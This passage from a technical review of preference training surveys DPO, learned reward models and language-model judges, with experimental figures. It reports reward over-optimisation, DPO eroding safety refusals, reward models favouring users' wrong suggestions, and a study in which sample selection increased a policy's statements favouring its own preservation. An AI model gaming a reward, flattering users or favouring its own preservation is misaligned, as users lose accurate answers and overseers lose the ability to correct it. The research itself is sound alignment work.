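| never | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The scores of "certainly" and "never" fall by the same amount, so the update doesn't change which one ranks higher. Razin and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training when responses have one token and hidden states stay frozen. The implicit reward ranks every training pair correctly but has 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens. The explicit reward can rank those pairs correctly if the hidden states already separate good answers from bad ones.

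### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then trained whole networks. In a small experiment, they used Persona, a dataset of statements that a model is asked to agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing replies, such as "A truthful reply is yes", as the chosen responses and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no", as the rejected responses. After training, both forms of reward ranked these replies perfectly, even for statements not used in training. They then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward ranked all of them correctly, whereas the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

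An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and an overlap in wording probably explains it. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected replies, so training would have made that opening less likely. The result supports the claim that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens, but the accuracy might have been closer to 50% if the paraphrases had opened differently.

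The main experiment used six instruction-tuned models of one to eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both forms on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, with the same learning rate and number of passes. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 produced the reworded test responses by paraphrasing them or translating them into French or Spanish. For RewardMATH, the researchers treated a second mathematics dataset as the change of wording. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

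| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Second mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The largest gap is on the second mathematics dataset, where the implicit reward did little better than guessing, although it was almost perfect on the first. The explicit reward's accuracy on UltraFeedback also fell, from 75.2% to 68.7%, when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses.

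Unlike Lin and colleagues, Razin and colleagues found a large gap on familiar chat data too. They suggest this is because new responses from the same dataset resemble the training responses in meaning but differ in wording. They also made five passes through a small dataset, until both forms ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, which may have encouraged memorisation.

When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward did better on two of the three test sets. It scored 73.7% on one mathematics set, compared with 51.3% for the explicit reward, and 83.0% on code, compared with 75.4%. On the third set, RewardMATH, both scored about 59%. When the rewards were trained on mathematics and tested on chat, both were close to guessing, so the near-tie in the last row of the table is little help in choosing between them. When they were tested on code instead,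 the implicit reward again led, by 74.0% to 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for these advantages to future work. The results don't conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who mainly compared chat and summarisation datasets.

Razin and colleagues tested two other differences between the forms that might have caused the gap. They computed the explicit reward from the average of the response's hidden states instead of only the last one, and they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change altered the overall pattern. They also asked the model whether a response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward generalised much like the explicit one, scoring 66.6% on the reworded UltraFeedback pairs and 91.8% on the second mathematics dataset. The model's probabilities can therefore work well as a reward if they are probabilities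 of a verdict on the response, and the weakness appears when the reward comes from the probabilities of the response's own words.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the way developers train the log-ratio also matters. They wanted a score for each step of a solution, but the usual training constrains only the total. If a correct two-step solution has a total score of 2, the loss is the same whether the steps score +1 and +1 or +5 and −3, although the second split marks a sound step as bad. They instead trained the average log-ratio at every point in a solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning steps, from 27.8 for a DPO reward to 39.1. Both figures are for log-ratios, so they don't show whether a better-trained log-ratio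 matches a separate scoring head.

### Is judging easier than generating?

A rival explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward is harder to learn. Raising a response's implicit reward also raises its probability relative to the reference model, so training the policy to score responses also trains it to generate them. If writing a good response is harder than recognising one, having to learn both might make the implicit reward less accurate. Lin and colleagues mention this conjecture and credit it to Dong and colleagues.

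Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, DPO produces the same policy as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. The proof requires that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. A reward model also cannot add information to the preference data it learned from. Yet the two-stage method usually does better than DPO in practice.

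Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that the rule for judging responses is often simpler than the rule for writing them, so a model can learn it from less data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They report evidence against several alternatives, including the idea that reinforcement learning merely keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

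Razin and colleagues reply that a model can rank answers correctly by its implicit reward without being able to generate correct ones, because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. Suppose a reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts. If training makes correct answers 150 times as likely and leaves wrong ones almost unchanged, then with β = 0.01 every correct answer scores about 0.05 higher than every wrong one, but the model still generates a correct answer only about once in seven million attempts. In general, they prove that a reward gap of δ between correct and incorrect answers is possible even if the probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β).

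They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward identified the valid route with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. The same model produced no valid routes when it had to generate one for each training and test network.

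This refutes the claim that a model must learn to generate before its implicit reward can judge. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' claim about the quality of the final policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why those differ. The experiment also favours the implicit reward, because all the routes use the same ten numbers and the test therefore contains no unfamiliar words. A task that combined difficult generation with varied wording would show more directly how much each contributes to the gap.

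### When the chosen response also becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so training can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and measures it by the fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability.

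Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from −40 to −43 during training, while the rejected one's falls from −42 to −55. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards go from zero to −0.3 and −1.3. The gap widens to 1, and the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred rises from 50% to 73%. But the policy is now about 20 times less likely to write the chosen response. A developer who tracks only the loss, the gap or the ranking accuracy would see steady improvement and miss this drop, which shows up in the chosen response's log-probability.

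The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

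The chosen answer "sure" gained probability in the earlier example, where hidden states were frozen, but displacement can occur when training also changes the hidden state. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number, initially 0, and its lists U_v are also single numbers: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Each answer starts with a probability of one third. To favour "No" over "Never", training increases the hidden state, because the gap between their totals equals that number. When the hidden state reaches 1, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", as intended, but its probability has fallen to 11%, while "Yes" has risen to 84% and "Never" has fallen to 4%. Real training also adjusts the lists, which can push "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

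For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Add up the hidden states before each token of the chosen response to get s⁺, and do the same for the rejected response to get s⁻. The score is

s⁺ · s⁻ − s⁺ · s⁺

The score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. Across groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. A simple measure of text overlap between the two responses did not predict this fall.

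*DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement partly to chosen and rejected responses having similar meanings, and reports that it occurs on test data as well as on the training pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update in favour of a response also raised the likelihood of similar responses. If the same holds for updates against a response, lowering the likelihood of a rejected response would also lower that of a similar chosen response.

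Displacement can undo safety training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues took models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled pairs of their responses to such prompts, and trained the models to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the chosen and rejected responses were often very similar. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

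The DPO loss did not reveal the fall in refusals because it scores only the responses in the training pairs, which may not include the harmful answers that gain probability. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model scores the policy's current responses, so it can penalise harmful answers once they appear. Adding a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards the probability of the chosen response prevented the fall. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

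## Learned reward models

A separate reward model can score any response, including those that are not in any preference pair. Developers can therefore keep scoring a policy's responses as the policy changes, without having people label each new batch. However, the reward model is a second network with its own errors, which the policy can learn to exploit.

### Training the scorer

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring head to a copy of the fine-tuned policy, then fitting its scores to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chosen response currently scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of 45%. The update then raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of 0.55, which is one minus that probability. Once the chosen response leads by 3 points, the weight is below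 0.05 and the pair has little further effect.

The gap between two responses' scores depends on how much annotators agree. If 70% of them prefer one response, the loss is lowest when that response scores log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than the other. If 95% prefer it, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. The gap therefore reflects how consistently annotators prefer one response, which can differ from how much better it is, since everyone might prefer a response that only fixes a typo. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the model has to estimate the level of agreement from similar pairs.

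### From scores to updates

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and the reward model gives A 2.0, B 1.8, C 0.5 and D −1.0.

Iterative DPO uses only the ranking. A program marks A as chosen and D as rejected, discards B and C, and runs DPO on the pair. After a round of updates, the new policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them. The label for A and D is probably correct, since a reward gap of 3 implies that A would win 95% of the time. But if the policy had written only A and B, the gap of 0.2 would imply only a 55% chance, and DPO would still receive the same label. DPO's loss keeps falling as A's log-ratio rises above B's, however large the difference becomes.

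Margin regression trains the policy on the size of the gap as well. For each pair it minimises the squared difference between the gap in the two implicit rewards and the gap in the reward model's scores. This is the loss that Fu and colleagues analysed for self-rewarding, with the reward model's score in place of the policy's log-probability. With β = 1 and every log-ratio starting at zero, the two methods would treat A's three pairs as follows:

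| Pair | Reward gap | Weight of DPO's first update | Regression's target for the log-ratio gap | Resulting change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | × 20 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | × 4.5 |
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | × 1.2 |

DPO would push equally hard on all three pairs, whereas regression initially pushes 15 times harder on A and D than on A and B. Regression also stops at its target and pulls the policy back if an update overshoots. If the four responses started out equally likely, fitting all the targets exactly would give A 48% of their combined probability, B 39%, C 11% and D 2%, as the closed-form solution does.

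Regression depends on the reward model's scale, and squared errors give a single extreme score a lot of influence. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) softens the label instead. It replaces DPO's label of 1, which treats the chosen response as certain to win, with w + (1 − w) · p, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the chosen response wins and w is a mixing weight. With w = 0.5, the label for A over B is 0.775. With w = 0, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2, the same target as in regression, but errors on very large gaps matter less because probabilities of 99% and 99.9% hardly differ.

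In direct reinforcement learning, GRPO would convert the four scores into advantages of 0.98, 0.81, −0.27 and −1.52, so it would reinforce B almost as strongly as A. DPO that compares only the best and worst responses ignores B.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Zhang, Zhou and Cai compared several of these methods on the same data. In place of human judges, they used a reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to label a set of dialogue pairs and later to evaluate the trained policies. Every policy started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate reward model on the labelled pairs, also starting from that Pythia model, and used it to label fresh responses in three rounds. They also repeated the experiment with some of the labels flipped. The table gives average win rates, in percent, against the starting model and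 the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| Margin regression, fixed pairs | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
| DPO with softened labels, fixed pairs | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

Iterative DPO had no more outside information than ordinary DPO, because its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs. Its nine-point lead must therefore come from making better use of them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai credit much of the lead to explicit scoring, which was also more accurate than the implicit reward on new responses in their tests. Softened labels support this explanation, because they use the reward model without any new responses and closed about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The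 paper calls softened labels and iterative DPO comparable, but iterative DPO scored nearly five points higher, and its use of new responses is a likely reason.

Flipping 45% of the labels reversed the result. The reward model could learn little that was reliable, but iterative DPO still used its rankings as if they were certain. The win rate fell from 19.3% after one round to 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three. The experiment with correct labels also somewhat favours reward models, because the simulated human preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

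Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the reward model fixed and varied how often they updated the policy that generated the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user prompts and scored the responses with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B. In one run, all the responses came from the starting policy. In others, they synced the generating policy with the policy in training every ten updates or at every update. The scores below use GPT-4o as the judge.

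| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, responses from the starting policy | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 59.1 | 54.3 |

How recently the responses were generated made a much larger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. One reason is that a reward model can only correct faults that appear in the responses it scores. Responses from the starting policy show that policy's faults, but after a few hundred updates the current policy may have different ones. Refreshing the responses every ten updates kept most of the benefit on AlpacaEval, and it lets developers generate them in large parallel batches.

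### Why accuracy does not predict training gains

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. On RewardBench 2, a recent benchmark, the reward model usually has to pick one good response out of four. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, which averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2. Four were at or near the top of the benchmark's leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model.

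A reward model's accuracy varies a great deal with the test. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) evaluated a 70-billion-parameter reward model that ranked 96.6% of pairs correctly on the original RewardBench and 75.0% on RM-Bench. Its accuracy was 52.4% on RM-Bench's hard section, where the worse response has the more attractive style.

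They then used different reward models to label five responses per prompt, made DPO pairs from the best and worst, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FsfairX, a much smaller reward model, scored 86.7% on RewardBench, ten points below the 70-billion-parameter model. Policies trained with the two had nearly equal win rates on AlpacaEval 2, 49.7% for FsfairX and 49.6% for the larger model. When win rates were adjusted for length, the larger model's policy led by 40.6% to 37.8%, but it scored lower on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

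Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the best policy for the KL-penalised objective depends on their size. Dividing all four scores in the example by 100 would leave their ranking unchanged, but with β = 1 the best policy would give the responses probabilities of 25.3%, 25.2%, 24.9% and 24.5%, so training would change almost nothing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tests this case by shrinking the differences between the responses' true rewards without changing their order. The resulting reward model is perfectly accurate, but a policy trained on it does worse than policies trained on less accurate reward models that separate responses more clearly.

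This problem affects methods that use raw scores. It doesn't affect DPO on the best and worst samples, which ignores the size of the scores, or GRPO, which cancels a uniform shrinkage when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For every method, though, benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to how well the reward model judges the policy's own responses, because benchmark pairs mostly come from other models. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whereas training pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest scores. A mistake that gives a bad response the top score therefore does far more damage than one that swaps two mediocre responses.

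### Over-optimisation

Stronger optimisation against a learned reward model can make a rare scoring error common, so that the score rises while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model scores almost everything sensibly but gives its highest scores to one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of the policy's samples. If a program draws 100 samples and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a bad one 63% of the time.

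Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large, fixed reward model played the part of human judgement and labelled training pairs for smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true score closely followed

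d · (a − b · d) when choosing the best of n samples

d · (a − b · log d) when using reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall, although the smaller model's own score keeps climbing. The peak comes at d = a/(2b) for choosing among samples and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, choosing among samples gains at most 1.25, at d = 2.5, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. Larger reward models and more training pairs gave higher peaks.

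Later experiments suggest that the damage can appear in tasks developers are not monitoring. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on general user requests with Athene's scores, the AlpacaEval win rate almost doubled, but accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500 and from 23.7% to 15.0% on a set of competition problems. The policy may simply have lost skills that these requests did not exercise. In a run that also included mathematics problems with automatic checks, MATH500 accuracy rose to 57.3%. Responses also grew longer during the runs on user requests alone, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards length and countered by choosing checkpoints on length-adjusted reward.

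A language model can complete an ordinary training run without over-optimising against its reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 GRPO updates with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 and a strong recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at their starting levels. The result changed when they tried to correct one of the reward model's biases.

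### Length, structure, jargon and flattery

Better responses often differ from worse ones in several ways, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't show that the reward model favours length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest similar. The language model then rewrote these versions without the feature, so that both versions in a pair had artefacts of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

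Four reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the response pairs for jargon and for vagueness. In those pairs, the models tended to score the jargon-laden or vague version higher, while people more often preferred the other one. The models heavily favoured lists and other visible structure, but people favoured them too, so the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The models favoured flattering responses about as often as people did, so removing that preference would make the models fit the preference labels less well.

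Small imbalances in the training data may be enough to produce these preferences. In a sample of the data, when only one response in a pair used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. For structure, the figure was 65.5%. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 72,000 preference pairs that contained no lists, and it favoured the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. Adding roughly 500 pairs in which only the chosen response had a list raised this to 77.5%. The same number of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. A few hundred pairs can have this effect because a list is easy to detect and, in those pairs, always predicts the label.

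DPO then transferred the preference to the language model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the reward models to label five responses per prompt from a Llama 3 model that already tended to use lists and bold text. Training with DPO on the best and worst responses increased its use of both, even when the labels came from the reward model whose training data contained no lists or bold text.

Attempts to remove a bias can overshoot. Fein and colleagues gave reward models three answers to an arithmetic problem: an incorrect one, a concise correct one and a wordy correct one. An older model favoured the wordy answer. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, favoured the concise correct answer and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above the wordy correct one. The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure"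 to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

The same paper tests agreement with the user on questions that each reward model can answer correctly by itself. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Removing one bias at a time

Developers can correct the data, the score or the network. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the data by adding pairs in which the exaggerated version was rejected, then trained the reward models further. Averaged over the five features, the models still disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and accuracy on RewardBench held up.

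Fein and colleagues average the final hidden states of wordy answers and of concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction p that represents wordiness. Before the last layer computes the score u · h, they remove the component of the hidden state h along p. This subtracts (u · p)(h · p) from the score, which is the part of the reward that comes from that direction. Removing the wordiness direction moved the correlation between length and reward towards zero for responses to the same prompt, and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. The method also reduced the penalty on expressions of doubt. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing the agreement direction also made the reward models less likely to favour users' correct suggestions.

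The choice of correction affects the policy trained with it. Shinoda and colleagues compared a simple length penalty with a method that finds the neurons most strongly correlated with length, bold text and three other features, and fixes those neurons' values at a typical level. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results for the resulting Llama policies.

| Source of labels | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
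|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model (2B) | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| Same, with a length deduction | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| Same, with neurons fixed | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |
| Large reward model (70B) | 49.6% | 40.6% | 2,201 |

The length deduction made answers much shorter and raised the length-adjusted score, but lowered the unadjusted win rate, which suggests that it also removed useful content. Fixing the neurons improved both measures and made the small reward model perform as well as one 35 times its size.

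None of these tests shows whether the policy has replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the GRPO run described above, deducting up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so checking only length and multiple-choice scores would have made the penalty look successful.

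Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already favoured confident answers. The rise in confidence is small, and the shorter format may have hurt factual accuracy directly, so the shift in optimisation from length to confidence may not explain the whole decline. The runs without the penalty show that ordinary training with this reward model did not cause the decline.

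They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out substitution, even with access to the true reward, because the trained policy depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Suppose one reference policy hedges equally often in short and long answers, while another hedges only in long ones. The same length penalty leaves the first policy's rate of hedging unchanged but lowers the second's. The reward model gets the same score on a fixed benchmark in both cases. One published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward across AlpacaEval prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter ones, and for three of those four, this preference was stronger than their preference for longer or shorter responses had been before the correction.

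Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two reference policies, either through short training runs or by selecting among samples, and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results. None of the 30 bias-correction papers they surveyed reported enough to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. Their own procedure can detect a shift only to a bias that researchers measure.

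### When the better answers are the biased ones

Even an unbiased reward model can increase a policy's bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study a policy whose good answers share an unwanted feature that its poor answers lack. Preference labels record which response is better, but not why, so rewarding the good answers also rewards the feature.

To create such a policy, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of response: good ones that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and poor ones that did not. The model learned to mention AI mainly when the prompt contained "can you", doing so in 42.4% of its responses to those prompts, compared with 11.8% of its responses to others.

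They then ran the usual procedure, in which the policy wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest and lowest formed a preference pair. Only the chosen response mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two responses had similar content, however, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human annotators produced almost the same imbalance, with only the chosen response mentioning AI in 36.1% of pairs and only the rejected one in 1.3%.

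A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word "AI", giving the higher score to the response that contained it in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. The share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to 60% when selecting the best of 16 samples, and to 100% with both PPO and DPO. Win rates against the original policy rose too, so the usual measure of success did not reveal the problem. In other experiments, selection also increased sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

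Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four existing ones that had not been trained on the policy's responses. All four scored the response without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. Yet when these models were used to choose among the policy's own samples, the share of chosen responses that mentioned AI still rose with the number of samples.

A policy's bias towards mentioning AI can grow even when the reward model penalises irrelevant mentions and ranks every pair of answers correctly. Suppose good answers deserve a score of 2 and poor ones 1, and the reward model deducts 0.2 for an irrelevant mention of AI. It then correctly scores the answer without the mention higher when two answers are otherwise equally good. But if all of this policy's good answers contain the mention and none of its poor ones do, the good answers score 1.8 and the poor ones 1. If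 half the samples are of each kind, the highest-scoring of four mentions AI 94% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the exact solution raises the share of answers that mention AI from 50% to 83%. A deduction of more than 1 point would stop the increase, but only by making the policy favour its poor answers.

Other experiments support this account. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned AI from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were about equally good. The effect also occurred without the trigger phrase, with the share rising from 45.4% to 97.2% for a policy that behaved this way on all prompts.

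Biased data can also harm a policy without this link between quality and bias. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models with PPO, using reward models fitted to the biased pairs. The share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the Llama model. In a test that mixed biased pairs into a normal dataset, a 5% share was enough for selection to increase the bias.

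The remedies they tried reduced the bias mainly by giving up quality. Two reward models designed to resist misleading features limited the share of responses containing the word to 59% and 67%, but the policies' win rates reached only 64% and 70%. A third allowed win rates above 90%, but every response contained the word. Repeatedly collecting new pairs from the trained policy and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round. By then, many new pairs mentioned AI in both responses, so the labels no longer favoured it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round. Looking for clusters of high-scoring and low-scoring responses revealed the trigger phrase, but with a false-positive rate of 56%.

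These policies were artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link arises in normal training. They also tested the four existing reward models only for selecting samples, not for training a policy. Weaker links are common. In the preference datasets that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, the preferred responses were longer on average, whether people or GPT-4 had chosen them. If a policy's more careful answers also tend to be longer, training it with a scorer unaffected by length would still make it more verbose.

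An outside reward model removes the most direct form of self-reinforcement, because responses are no longer preferred just for being likely under the policy. But the policy still writes the candidates, and a single score for the whole response reinforces everything the better candidates have in common, including unwanted features. This bias grows even when the reward model makes no errors, so using one whose errors are independent of the policy's does not solve the problem. Training needs good answers without the unwanted features, and if the policy almost never writes them, they have to come from another model or a person.

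## Language models as judges

A judge model is a language model that developers prompt in ordinary language to score or compare responses. It needs no scoring head, and developers can change the criteria by editing the prompt. The judge may come from an unrelated developer, be closely related to the policy, or be the policy itself. In the last case, the same weights produce both the responses and the reward.

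### From a prompt to a reward

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, one or two responses, and instructions for the verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three formats. In direct assessment, the judge gives a response a numerical score. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In rubric-based evaluation, it states whether a response meets each criterion in a given list, such as "no commas". The reward is then the fraction of criteria met, or a weighted sum if some matter more than others.

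A program can read the verdict from the judge's text or use the probabilities of the possible verdicts. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had the judge write an explanation before choosing A or B, and scored response A as p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, A scores 0.75.

The order of two responses can affect a judge's verdict more than their content does. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared pairs of responses in both orders. They picked the first response 78% of the time, and in 55.4% of pairs their two verdicts conflicted. Random errors alone cannot explain a conflict rate above 50%. If a judge picks the response it rates higher with probability p each time, its verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which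 is at most 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first response with probability q, they conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)². For q = 0.88 this is 79%, which is about the Gemma judge's conflict rate.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two responses in both orders and average the results. If response A scores 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its final score is 0.65. If the judge only names a winner, conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Averaging cancels a pure preference for first place, but each tie removes a pair the policy could have learned from.

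### The policy as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the policy its own judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on sample answers and on sample evaluations derived from human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and was prompted to grade each one out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a DPO pair. After training, the updated model wrote and graded the responses for the next round.

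Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. It also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its average answer more than doubled in length, and the win rates were not adjusted for this, so some of their increase may come from longer answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the better ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%. In the DICE experiments, however, prompted self-grading brought smaller gains than the length-corrected log-ratio.

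Although both use the policy's weights, a prompted verdict is a different quantity from a log-probability reward:

log-probability reward: log π(y | x)

prompted verdict: π("A" | judging prompt containing x, y and y′)

When a language model judges a response, it takes the response as input and predicts the words of an evaluation rather than the words of the response. It can therefore give a high score to a response it would almost never write. A verdict can also rank reworded answers well when the probabilities of the answers' own words fail to, as Razin and colleagues found using the probability of "Yes".

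The judging prompt also adds information about what the developers want, but it cannot supply facts that the model never learned.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses are often better than the alternatives.

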